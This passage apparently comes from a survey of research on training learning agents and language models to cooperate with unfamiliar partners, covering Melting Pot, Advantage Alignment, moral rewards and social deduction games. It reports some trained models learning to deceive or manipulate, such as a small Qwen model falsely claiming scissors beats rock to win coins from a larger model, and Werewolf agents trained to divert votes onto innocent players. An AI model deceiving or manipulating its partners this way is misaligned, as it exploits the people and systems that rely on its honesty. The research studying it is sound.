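None of these tests involved an unfamiliar partner. In the main experiments every agent used the same policy, so a hider's teammates were copies of itself, and the two teams' interests were completely opposed. The experiment is good evidence that opponents can keep giving a learner new problems, but it provides little evidence about cooperation with strangers.

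### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for learning agents. It begins with a game, or "substrate", consisting of a map, the objects on it and the rules for earning reward. In one version of the stag hunt, eight players walk around collecting stag and hare tokens. When one player zaps another, both receive a reward based on the tokens they are carrying. A player with three stag tokens and one hare token counts as choosing stag three-quarters of the time.

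Researchers may train their agents on the game by any method and for any length of time. Leibo and colleagues trained one agent for each player position, all together, for a billion steps. The agents being tested are called focal agents.

The designers prepare a background population of bots that the focal agents never meet in training. They reward these bots for particular behaviour, such as collecting stag tokens, and sometimes add a simple script. In Clean Up, one of the games, players must keep a river clean for food to grow, and the designers made a bot that cleans only while others are cleaning.

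A scenario combines a game with a background population and specifies how many players are focal agents and how many come from that population. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether a few unfamiliar players disrupt how they interact with each other. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to the background population. In another test, copies of a single focal agent fill every position, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

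Residents scored higher than visitors in a game where two players score only if they meet while carrying the same colour, and no colour is better than another. Agents using A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged 4.4 points in training. Seven of them still averaged 4.0 when one stranger joined. But a single agent visiting seven strangers who all preferred one colour scored between 1.1 and 2.7, depending on the colour. Learning to agree among themselves had not prepared the agents to adopt someone else's convention.

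The score for a scenario is the average total reward of the focal agents, leaving out what the background bots earn. Since rewards differ greatly between games, Leibo and colleagues rescale the result:

score = (agents' reward − worst reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

An agent that moves at random usually earns the lowest reward, and an "exploiter" usually earns the highest. The exploiter is trained on the test scenario itself, so it has already practised with partners that the other agents have never met.

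### Why the best training partners made poor preparation

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three methods: A3C; V-MPO, which had done well on single-agent tasks; and OPRE, which was designed for games with several agents. They trained a selfish and a prosocial version of each. Selfish agents learned from their own reward, and prosocial agents learned from the group's average reward. The two versions of OPRE earned the following points in the stag hunt.

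| Partners | Selfish | Prosocial | Random moves | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Those it trained with** | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 | – |
| **Seven stag players** | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 | 65.9 |
| **Seven hare players** | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 54.4 |
| **Six reciprocators and another focal agent** | 40.4 | 27.7 | 4.0 | 53.8 |

The prosocial agents did better than the selfish ones in training but worse with every set of strangers. With strangers that hunted hare, the selfish agent had a rescaled score of 0.47 and the prosocial agent 0.02. Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting. The prosocial agents had practised only with others that hunted stag, so they never learned to stop hunting stag when a partner would not join in.

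That explanation is incomplete, because they also did badly among stag players, who should have been ideal partners. Reward sharing may be partly responsible. An agent that receives the group's average reward benefits when its teammates hunt, so it has less reason to seek out encounters itself. The researchers mention this "lazy agent" problem as a general weakness of prosocial training but did not isolate its effect here.

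Prosocial training was sometimes essential. In Clean Up, selfish agents earned nothing in training under all three methods, because each left cleaning the river to the others, while the prosocial versions averaged between 37 and 189 points. In another game, apples stop growing if players strip a patch bare. Selfish agents averaged about 16 points in training and prosocial ones between 51 and 66. Agents moving at random got 30, presumably because they were too inefficient to use up the apples.

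Across all the scenarios, V-MPO did best, followed by OPRE and A3C, though the three were close in mixed-motive games. The prosocial versions did worse overall than the selfish ones. This ranking depends on what the score counts. In the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, selfish A3C agents averaged only 7.1 points with each other, compared with 20.0 for the prosocial version, so they had evidently learned to defect. Among strangers who forgive one defection before they start defecting on everyone, the selfish agents averaged 52.3 and the prosocial ones 8.7. Much of that 52.3 probably came at the expense of partners who were still cooperating. Leibo and colleagues found that the strangers earned more, on average, alongside prosocial agents.

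Agents can also overfit by dividing up the work. In a game where players keep two chemical cycles running, OPRE agents averaged 237.9 points in training. When copies of a single agent filled every position, the average fell to 1.5. Each agent had learned one part of the job and relied on the others for the rest.

### What the scores leave out

A good Melting Pot score shows that an agent can deal with new partners in a game it already knows, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent can handle new situations. In the 2021 experiments, researchers trained a separate group of agents for each of 21 games, so no agent had to recognise that something it had learned in the stag hunt might be useful in the river-cleaning game.

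Version 2.0 of Melting Pot has over 50 games and 250 scenarios. In its first results, A3C, renamed ACB, moved from last to first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think the main cause was a component that keeps rewards of very different sizes on a common scale, which V-MPO already had in 2021 and A3C did not. If so, the earlier ranking reflected engineering more than any difference in social skill.

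In the new release, prosocial agents still did worse overall, but they now did best in several games, including the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. The release added two-player repeated versions of both games and changed the training setup, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible. All the methods scored close to random with strangers in the cooking games, rock-paper-scissors and capture the flag.

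The rescaled scores can also mislead. In more than ten scenarios the exploiter did no better than an agent moving at random, which makes the other agents' scores look too high. In one cooking scenario the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of competent bots. In a game called Coins, random play loses so many points that every method appears to do well, although none of them learned to cooperate. A later contest used a different scale, so its scores can't be compared with these. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a contest score above 1 means that an entry beat the best of the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines, and a score below 0 means that it did worse than the worst of them.

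### Practice with past versions

If agents fail because their partners were too alike, more varied partners should help. *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses earlier versions of the agents themselves as the varied partners. Its method, ranked policy memory, saves policies throughout training and sorts them by how much reward the agents were earning at the time. At the start of some games, it gives each player a stored policy by choosing a reward level at random and then a policy from that level. Choosing the level first keeps weak early policies from being picked most of the time, since they far outnumber good ones. In the stag hunt, more than 600 of the stored policies came from the low end of the reward range.

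The researchers tested RPM on one scenario from each of six Melting Pot games. It raised rewards by up to about 402% on average compared with MAPPO, the same learning method without the memory. The percentage is so high partly because MAPPO's rewards were very low. In the stag hunt scenario with seven stag players, the RPM agents reached about 14 points after 200 million training steps. The plain selfish A3C agents of 2021 had averaged 34.2 after a billion steps in what appears to be the same scenario. Differences in software and training make this a rough comparison, but it suggests that RPM was making up for short training as well as narrow practice.

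Without the sorting, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.22 in the colour-matching game, but only from 10.56 to 9.78 in the prisoner's dilemma. Sorting the policies into levels that were too broad lowered the prisoner's dilemma average more, to 4.24. Qiu and colleagues say that finding the right width takes several attempts.

Old policies are also a limited substitute for strangers. They differ mainly in skill, while strangers may also differ in strategy, such as whether they cooperate or defect. If the agents never went through a phase of punishing defectors, for example, the memory will contain no punishers to practise with.

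### Changing the world instead of the partner

More recent work suggests that agents can learn to coordinate with new partners without practising with a variety of them. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by ordinary self-play but changed the layout of the world in every game.

The first experiment used a very simple game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares. Agents lose 1 point per step, and both receive 3 points for every step in which they occupy different green squares. With a fixed layout, self-play produces arbitrary habits such as "red goes up, blue goes down", much like the robots' swerving. Training with a pool of different partners helps because the agent learns to go up when the other goes down, but that agent still fails if the squares move.

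The agents trained on changing layouts did better in both respects. The researchers tested them with partners from separate training runs, on a layout excluded from training. On a scale where 1 means collecting the full reward at every step, the agents scored 0.931. A perfect player would score 0.955, since it needs three steps to reach its square. The agents also did well on 100 other new layouts.

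Training in new places helps prepare an agent for new partners, probably because a rule like "red goes up" stops working when the squares keep moving, so a pair has to rely on something that holds everywhere, such as which square is closer to whom. Fewer such rules exist, so two separate training runs are more likely to arrive at the same one. Jha and colleagues describe the result as learning general norms of cooperation.

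Jha and colleagues then tested agents in Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and prepare orders together. Their program can generate about 10^17 different kitchens from five standard floor plans. After 3 billion training steps with each method, agents trained in varied kitchens coordinated better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with varied partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues had also trained agents on generated kitchens in 2024, but those agents did poorly with new partners. Jha and colleagues point out that some of those earlier kitchens were impossible to cook in, while theirs are always solvable. Variety may therefore help only if the generated problems can be solved.

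Of the learning experiments so far, this one comes closest to testing new partners and new situations together. However, only the kitchen layout changes, and the two players always want the same thing, so an agent never has to consider whether its partner might gain by letting it do all the work. Many of the unfamiliar partners were also trained with the same method, which makes them easier to work with than an arbitrary stranger.

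### Working out who the partner is

In a social dilemma, a good policy has to depend on what the partner is like. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to find this out during the game. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas and could use all the earlier rounds to choose their next move. Half the games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple programs. Each program was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random and did not tell the agent which kind of partner it had.

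Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting when the researchers removed the simple programs, or kept the programs but told each agent at the start who its partner was. Cooperation therefore depended on agents having to work out their partner's behaviour, even though extra information about a partner might be expected to help.

Weis and colleagues explain this with further experiments. They first trained an agent only against the simple programs, and it learned to identify each one during the game and switch to the most profitable reply. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's most profitable choice while the extorting agent keeps most of the benefit.

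An example with the caps shows how extortion works. Suppose Rose bases each move on the previous round. She cooperates eight times out of nine if both players cooperated, half the time if only she did, one time in three if only Bill did, and never if neither did. If Bill always defects, the two soon settle into mutual defection and earn 1 point a round each. If he always cooperates, he averages 2.25 points a round and Rose averages 3.5. If Bill adapts to his partner, he will therefore cooperate, even though Rose earns more.

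Finally, the researchers trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each pressured the other to cooperate, and both gradually did. This explains why the agents failed when they knew who their partner was. An agent that does not need to learn about its partner during the game does not adjust to what the partner does, so the partner cannot push it towards cooperation.

Opponent-shaping methods usually assume something about how an opponent learns, or divide the agents into fast and slow learners. These agents needed neither, and Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in a similar way because they also adapt to what they have just seen. That remains a conjecture, as the experiment used one small game with two possible moves. The agents cooperated because their partners could retaliate. Against a program that always cooperates, training still rewarded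 them for defecting every time.

Partners are harder to predict when they are out of sight. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests a method for this problem in a version of Overcooked where an agent sees only the five-by-five area around it. The method did better than those it was compared with when playing with 12 partners that had different preferences. It also came first in a two-player version of a Melting Pot mining game. The players share a goal in both games, so the agent had to predict what its partner would do next, but not whether the partner could be trusted.

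### The Bayesian Reciprocator

A different approach is to write the principle of reciprocity into the agent and leave it to learn only about its partners. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, published in 2025, call their agent the Bayesian Reciprocator. "Theory of mind" is the ability to infer what others want and believe from what they do. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

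U = own payoff + Σ (other player's payoff × belief that this player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator)

The agent values a partner's payoff as much as its own if it is certain that the partner is of its own kind, and ignores that payoff if it is certain that the partner isn't. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that the partner is of its own kind and divides the rest equally among the other types it knows of, such as a selfish player and an altruist who always values everyone equally.

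Suppose Bob, a Bayesian Reciprocator, can give up 1 point so that Alice gets 3. Giving is worth −1 + 3b to him, where b is the probability he assigns to her being like him, so he gives whenever b is above one third. If b starts at 0.5, he gives. Now suppose Alice had the first turn and kept her point. A reciprocator or an altruist would have kept it only by accident. If accidents happen 2.5% of the time, as in most of the researchers' simulations, b drops to about 0.025 and Bob keeps his point too. If she had given, b would have risen to about 0.66.

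The agent also considers why a partner refused, which tit for tat cannot do. If Bob had kept his point first, a reciprocator in Alice's position would have good reason to refuse him, so her refusal would only count against her being an altruist and would leave his belief at about 0.66.

Because the rule uses payoffs, it also works in games the agent has never played. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this with a program that creates a new game for every interaction. The games vary in the number of options, the costs, the benefits and sometimes the number of players, and no option is labeled "cooperate" or "defect". Tit for tat cannot play these games because it has no way to identify which move to copy.

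The researchers simulated populations of ten players in which successful types spread because others copied them. When each pair met only once or twice, selfish players did best. With three or more interactions per pair, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type. With nine, it stayed ahead of selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were accidents. It could also sustain cooperation when no pair met twice, if enough players observed what the others did. That cooperation broke down when players misperceived 7.5% or more of what they saw, because each one assumes that everybody has seen the same thing.

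The Bayesian Reciprocator was also the most successful type in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, in nearly all the conditions tested, when it competed with tit for tat, extortion and other established strategies. Cooperation among the older strategies collapsed when the accident rate exceeded 10%, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still came out ahead at rates of 20–30%. It more readily treats a defection as an accident the longer its partner has behaved well.

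These results show that one general rule can support cooperation across an endless variety of games. Whether an agent would discover the rule by trial and error remains untested, because the researchers supplied it. The researchers also gave the agent the costs and benefits of every option, including the options it didn't choose.

Every game in this test was new to the agent, but its partners always belonged to types on its list, which is almost the reverse of Melting Pot, where agents meet new partners in a familiar game. If the agent met a partner who reciprocates but never forgives an accident, it would have to treat that partner as whichever listed type fitted best.

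## Experiments that train language models on games with fixed payoffs

Agents in game worlds usually start from random moves, whereas a language model has already been trained on many texts about bargaining, fairness and betrayal before its first game. When it trains on a game with fixed payoffs, the rules rather than a judge model determine the reward for each choice.

### Learning to complete a deal

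In Deal or No Deal, two players split five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items and can score at most 10 points from its share. The players exchange messages, and then each secretly submits a list of the items it wants. If the lists add up to exactly what is available, both players score, and otherwise both get nothing.

Liao and colleagues used this game in 2024 to train GPT-3.5 by self-play. They gave each player the reward

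reward = own points + λ × partner's points

and tried three values of λ. At 0 the game is semi-competitive, since each player wants the best items but needs a deal to get anything. At 1 the players share a single total and the game is fully cooperative. At −1 it is strictly competitive.

In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the transcripts of players whose reward was above average, and repeated the process up to ten times. The reward only determines which transcripts the model imitates, so the model cannot learn a strategy that never appears in its own play.

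The average scores in the first two versions rose steeply.

| Game | Partner | Before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Semi-competitive** | Copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 14-fold |
| **Semi-competitive** | Human | 0.8 | 4.9 | 6-fold |
| **Cooperative** | Copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 | 17-fold |
| **Cooperative** | Human | 4.6 | 11.6 | 2.5-fold |

The ratios are so large mainly because the starting model could barely play. GPT-3.5 invented items, contradicted itself and broke the format, and it reached a valid agreement with its copy in only 6.8% of games. Its average of 0.4 over all semi-competitive games therefore works out at roughly 6 points per completed deal, about what the trained model scored per deal. GPT-4, with no training on the game, averaged 4.3 and 8.8 in the two versions. The trained GPT-3.5 scored less than 1.4 times as high.

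The starting score also explains why the ratio was smallest for cooperative play with humans. People who shared the model's goal steered it away from mistakes, for example by suggesting what to propose, so it scored 4.6 before any training. Its final score with people was almost as high as with a copy of itself.

Liao and colleagues invited 60 crowd workers to play, paid them for each point they earned, and collected 1,175 games. During training, the share of games with people that ended in agreement rose from 13.3% to 76.5% in the semi-competitive version and from 32.7% to 64.0% in the cooperative one. But scores with people did not rise with training once the researchers counted only semi-competitive games that ended in a deal. Only 49% of all semi-competitive games with people ended in a division in which neither side could have gained more without the other getting less.

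With people, the trained model was therefore better at following the rules and finishing a deal, but showed little sign of better bargaining. This is still useful, and the model did not learn to deceive in the process. The researchers used GPT-4 to check the transcripts, and it classed 27% of the model's messages in the semi-competitive setting as false or inconsistent before training and 6% afterwards.

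Self-play raised scores much less when GPT-3.5 had already learned to play through fine-tuning on sample games. Its cooperative score with people rose from 11.0 to 11.7. Its semi-competitive score rose from 4.8 to 5.7 when the sample games came from human players, and from 4.2 to 5.8 when they came from GPT-4. A third round of self-play lowered all three scores.

The strictly competitive version failed, even though it is the only one of the three to which a self-play guarantee could apply. That guarantee depends on reaching an equilibrium, which a few rounds of imitation may not do. The model learned to list the items its opponent should receive instead of the items it should receive itself. Two copies that made this same switch still submitted matching lists, so agreements became more common in self-play. With people, the model failed to agree in roughly 95% of preliminary games, and it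 did not improve against GPT-4. Like the robots that learned to swerve left, it had learned a convention that its new partners did not share.

### Greed as the default result

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on their rewards in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. The games were the prisoner's dilemma with the moves renamed A and B, a game of dividing items without talking, and a new game called Trust-and-Split.

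In Trust-and-Split, two players each receive a private hand of rock, paper or scissors and then divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Both players send a message, then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Both hands then become public, so each player can find out whether the other lied.

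Two players who always ask for everything get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If they always give all the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50, but each has to trust that the partner will return the favour when the hands change.

The researchers first used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns from its own reward. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they began with some willingness to cooperate and lost it during training. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly but still ask for all the coins.

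The same kind of training produced agents that took advantage of larger models. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B set to reason only briefly. The smaller model learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and requested fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result.

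### Advantage Alignment

To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method first developed for small networks. The "advantage" of a move is how much better the results were after it than they usually are. They estimated it by running several games from the same random starting conditions and comparing the later rewards in one game with the average in the others.

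Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely when its advantage to the agent is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

credit at round t = Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Here A is the agent's own advantage and B is its partner's. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives older rounds less weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. When β is 0, the formula reduces to the one for ordinary reinforcement learning.

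The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has been doing lately. If the sum is positive, the agent gets extra credit for moves that help its partner, and if it is negative, the agent loses credit for them. Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, with β at 1 and γ at 0.9. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was +1, and there were no earlier rounds, the added term is 1.62 and the total credit is +0.62, so training encourages generosity. If the previous advantage was −1, the total is −2.62 and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous when it has been doing well and to stop when it has been doing badly, which gives its partner a reason to treat it well.

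The calculation needs the partner's rewards only during training. The finished agent sees what any other player would see. It also played about half its training games against earlier versions of itself.

The average points per round in Trust-and-Split show the difference from two simpler rewards.

| What the agent learned from | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
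|---|---|---|---|
| **Its own reward** | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Both players' total reward** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents that learned from the total reward resemble the prosocial agents in Melting Pot, which did well with each other but badly with strangers. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment benefited less from cooperation but were better protected against greed. Their average of 41.6 was also lowered by two of the eight training runs, which ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46.

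In the game where agents divide items without talking, Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8 with each other, compared with 82.5 for greedy agents. They were not entirely fair, however, since in Trust-and-Split they earned 44.9 when paired with agents trained on total reward, which earned 37.1.

In the most demanding test, Piche and colleagues froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. The new agent learned to cooperate, whereas an agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit that model. This is good evidence that the Advantage Alignment agent's strategy can resist exploitation by a learning opponent in a game the agent was trained on.

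The method is less reliable across models. In all three training runs with Olmo 3, the model began producing malformed text, even though the researchers used the same settings as for Qwen. They also tested each agent only in the game it had trained on, so the results cover new partners but not new situations.

### A moral rule and a moral goal

Another way to change what a model learns is to write a moral principle into its reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this with a small Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters) and tested whether it applied the principle elsewhere. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, answering "action1" to cooperate or "action2" to defect. The prompt showed the payoffs and the moves from the previous round.

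One version of the agent received its own game payoff as its reward. A second lost 3 points for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and game payoffs did not affect its reward. The researchers call this reward deontological, meaning it judges actions by whether they obey a norm. A third, utilitarian version received the two players' combined payoff. All three received −6 for any answer other than the two permitted ones.

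The selfish agent learned to defect. Steady cooperation would have earned more against a tit-for-tat opponent over many rounds, so the agent probably learned mainly from each round's immediate payoff. The rule-based agent almost entirely stopped defecting against cooperators, and the utilitarian agent learned to cooperate. Moral rewards could also partly undo selfish training. Agents that spent the first half of their training on the selfish reward and the second half on a moral one behaved much like those trained only on the moral reward.

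Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents on four other games against a partner that moved at random. These were the stag hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky (two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers), and a coordination game in which the highest total payoff requires defection. The moves had new names, "action3" and "action4".

The rule carried over well. In all four games, the rule-based agent rarely defected against a partner who had just cooperated. The utilitarian goal did not carry over in the same way. The utilitarian agent cooperated almost every time, even when defecting would have raised the combined payoff.

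The training game helps explain this. Cooperating always raises the total in the prisoner's dilemma, so an agent that tried to maximize the total earned the same reward as one that simply cooperated. The two behaved differently only when the payoffs changed. The rule, by contrast, refers only to the partner's last move, so an agent can follow it without considering the payoffs.

These games differ in payoffs and equilibria as well as wording, but they still have two players, two moves and the same prompt format. The new names may also have made the test easier than it looks, because the cooperative move always had the lower number. An agent that had learned to prefer lower-numbered actions would have appeared to cooperate.

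Two further tests suggest that some of the apparent moral learning may have been tied to the original names. When the researchers swapped the names' meanings, the agents could not reverse what they had learned. When the researchers used the names in prompts that gave no payoffs, the agents often chose as they had in the prisoner's dilemma, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another agent's previous action.

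### One persuasive teammate

A trained agent can also affect a group by changing what its untrained partners do. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the Red-Black Game, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Team members take turns recommending a move and giving their reasons, then vote on whether to play black (cooperate) or red (defect). Each team gains 3 points if both play black and loses 3 if both play red. If only one plays red, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds multiply these payoffs by 3, 5 and 10, which makes betrayal more tempting.

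The trained agent learned by imitation, with no reward for winning. A larger model, Kimi-K2, generated arguments for cooperation in simulated games, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on them. They kept only examples in which the speaker chose to cooperate for everyone's good, whatever the other team had done, and removed any reasoning based on retaliation. Advantage Alignment takes almost the opposite approach, teaching an agent to make its generosity conditional.

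The researchers tested the agents on three versions of the game that they had kept out of training. These versions kept the same rules but presented the game as a trade war, a dispute over computer chips, or a plain description of the payoffs. When one trained agent joined four untrained teammates, their team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. A team of five trained agents cooperated 95.6% of the time.

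The effect of training a single agent depended largely on the story. In a separate set of five runs per condition, one trained agent raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in the chip story but only from 32% to 36% in the trade war. The average of 62.2% therefore hides cases in which a single trained agent made little difference.

Arguments seem to account for most of the effect. When the trained agent could state its vote but not give reasons, cooperation reached only 38%. It reached 41% when the trained agent was replaced with one fine-tuned on general reasoning examples. Both figures are above 24.8%, so part of the original rise may not have come from persuasion.

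The same method can also spread defection. Hsing and colleagues trained an agent to argue for playing red, the move that defects, and placed it among untrained Llama models, whose cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

### From team votes to trading for survival

Hsing and colleagues next placed the trained model, without further training, in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents live on a 20-by-20 grid. Every agent needs both sugar and spice to survive, but half use up sugar faster and the other half spice, so they have reason to trade. Agents meet in pairs, talk and negotiate an exchange, and then each decides whether to hand over what it promised.

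In a population of only trained agents, 91.5% of encounters ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6% in an untrained population. Starvation caused 15% of deaths among trained agents and 87% among untrained agents. Every agent in both populations had instructions to exploit others, so the training evidently outweighed the prompt.

The trained agents in this comparison interacted with each other, so it does not test how one trained agent influences four others. None of them met an agent that followed the exploitation instruction more closely than they did.

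A second experiment comes closer to that question by mixing trained agents, this time with altruistic instructions, into a population of untrained agents with neutral ones. Trades between the two kinds succeeded between 76% and 83% of the time. Trades between two untrained agents succeeded 34.8% of the time in a population with no trained agents, 34.5% when trained agents made up a fifth of the population, and 38.2% when they made up half. The improvement was larger late in the simulation with half trained agents, when the rate reached 55.3%, compared with 17.9% at the same stage without trained agents. Cooperation did spread, but it took far more trained agents than the team game had suggested.

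Sugarscape adds movement, scarcity and private negotiations, and it has no team vote. Agents still choose whether to honour or break their agreements, so each trade contains something like a prisoner's dilemma.

The researchers also tried a public goods game, which has no two-way choice or vote. Players instead decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Contributions by untrained agents rose from 58.5 to 73.4 as the number of trained agents increased from zero to four. This is some evidence of transfer beyond the prisoner's dilemma, though the effect was much weaker than in the original game. We don't know how well an agent trained to cooperate unconditionally would cope with a deceptive partner.

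### When earlier games teach the wrong lesson

Practice can also leave agents worse prepared for a new game. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, gave groups of four language models a curriculum leading up to a ten-round public goods game. After each earlier game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the prompts for later games without changing the models' weights.

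In the final game, each player received 20 tokens per round and could put any number into a shared pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each contributed token therefore returned 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it but raised the group's total by 0.6. Players could then spend a token to take three from someone else.

| Preparation | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| **None** | 211.7 |
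| **One similar, shorter game** | 199.0 |
| **Three earlier games in random order** | 182.0 |
| **Three earlier games in order of difficulty** | 153.6 |

The full curriculum lowered earnings by 27.4%. Each player would have finished with 200 tokens if nobody had contributed or punished anyone, and with 320 if everyone had contributed everything. Contributions can only increase the group's total, so players whose average fell below 200 must have lost the difference through punishment.

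The written lessons caused the problem. When agents played the same sequence of games but received bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully", the average was 251.1. The early games were three-round prisoner's dilemmas, in which defection is the equilibrium, and the lessons taught the agents to expect betrayal. Expectations of betrayal appeared in 62% of the reasoning samples from the full curriculum and in fewer than 5% of those with bland advice.

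The final game differed from the short games in having more rounds, variable contributions and a way to punish free riders. The agents applied a conclusion from the short games that no longer held in the final one. The experiment provides little evidence about what training the weights would do. Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that a curriculum starting with coordination games might have worked better.

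They contrast this result with the benefits of communication, but the evidence for those benefits comes mainly from a different game, a four-player stag hunt. Each player earned 10 points if all four hunted the stag. If anyone hunted a hare, the stag hunters got nothing and the hare hunters got 3 points each. Groups of four different models never chose the stag without communication, and chose it 48.3% of the time when each player could first send the others one word. A message is especially useful in this game because no player gains by hunting a hare when the others are sure to hunt the stag.

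When the researchers added one-word messages to the public goods game, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Players who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. Messages worked better with a multiplier of 4 instead of 1.6, raising contributions from 55% to 100% and slightly increasing earnings. But in a group of four, that multiplier returns every contributed token in full to the player who gave it, so players gain nothing by keeping their tokens.

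### Reading and influencing players with hidden roles

Communication is harder to trust in social deduction games because some players have secret loyalties. In Werewolf, villagers vote to remove suspected wolves while the wolves try to avoid detection. In Avalon, players choose teams for missions that hidden traitors try to sabotage. The game program stores every player's role, so it can score guesses and votes without using another model to judge them.

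Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, first rewarded a model only when its side won. Training was erratic across six games. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. A win can follow from a good deduction, a teammate's argument or an opponent's mistake, so the final result gives the model little information about which of its actions helped.

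Agents that always played the Assassin in Avalon were an exception and improved steadily. The Assassin can win at the end by identifying one opponent, Merlin, so these agents' reward depended much more directly on one skill. They learned to say very little during the game and save their effort for the final guess.

The researchers then rewarded specific skills. Models became better at working out hidden roles from what players said and how they voted. One Qwen model improved its accuracy in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, it improved most at identifying the wolves after several days of play, when it had more evidence. Its score on the third day rose from about 0.34 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

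Training also made models more influential, though less consistently. In one test, the agent tried to divert votes from a hidden wolf to a non-wolf player it had chosen. Success rose by 28.7% for one model but only 2.1% for another. In Avalon, success at persuading others to approve or reject a proposed team rose by between 10.6% and 21.3%.

Trying to influence other players can make a model play worse if its judgement is poor. In a separate test that changed only the prompt, Zhang and colleagues asked models to plan how to influence others, and Qwen3-4B's win rate in Werewolf fell from 21% to 12%. When they also asked it to state its beliefs about the hidden roles, its win rate rose to 34%.

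Finally, they trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for identifying roles, swaying votes and reaching useful intermediate results. They did not reward winning, yet the win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Rewarding these smaller skills gave the models a much clearer training signal than the final result had.

The trained villagers then played 100 games against wolves controlled by each of nine models. Their win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B, which is good evidence that their skills carried over to unfamiliar opponents. But they did not have to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates or adapt to new rules, because all the villagers used the same trained policy and the game was the one they had practised.

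Zhang and colleagues also report ratings of recorded nine-player games on a scale from 1 to 5, with 89 ratings each for the untrained and trained models. The overall score rose from 1.43 to 2.52, and the score for influence and coordination from 1.54 to 2.70. The trained model still scored below the middle of the scale. Ratings for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, a difference that could be due to chance.

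People probably did not give all these ratings. The paper attributes them to invited human participants, but it also mentions an "evaluator model family" and a check for overlap between the evaluator and one of the opposing models, Qwen3.7-Plus. This suggests that a language model rated many of the games, perhaps the 148 in the main matched comparison, which would leave only 30 ratings from people. The paper also describes one of its training curves as a placeholder for an unfinished run, so its results are best treated as preliminary. The people who did give ratings saw finished games with every role revealed, so they did not have to decide, while playing, whether to trust one of these agents.

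## Experiments that train language models in role-played conversations

A program can identify the winner of a Werewolf game, but most role-played conversations have no such winner, so researchers usually use a judge model's scores as the training reward. The results of training then depend heavily on how good those scores are.

### A chair on a patio

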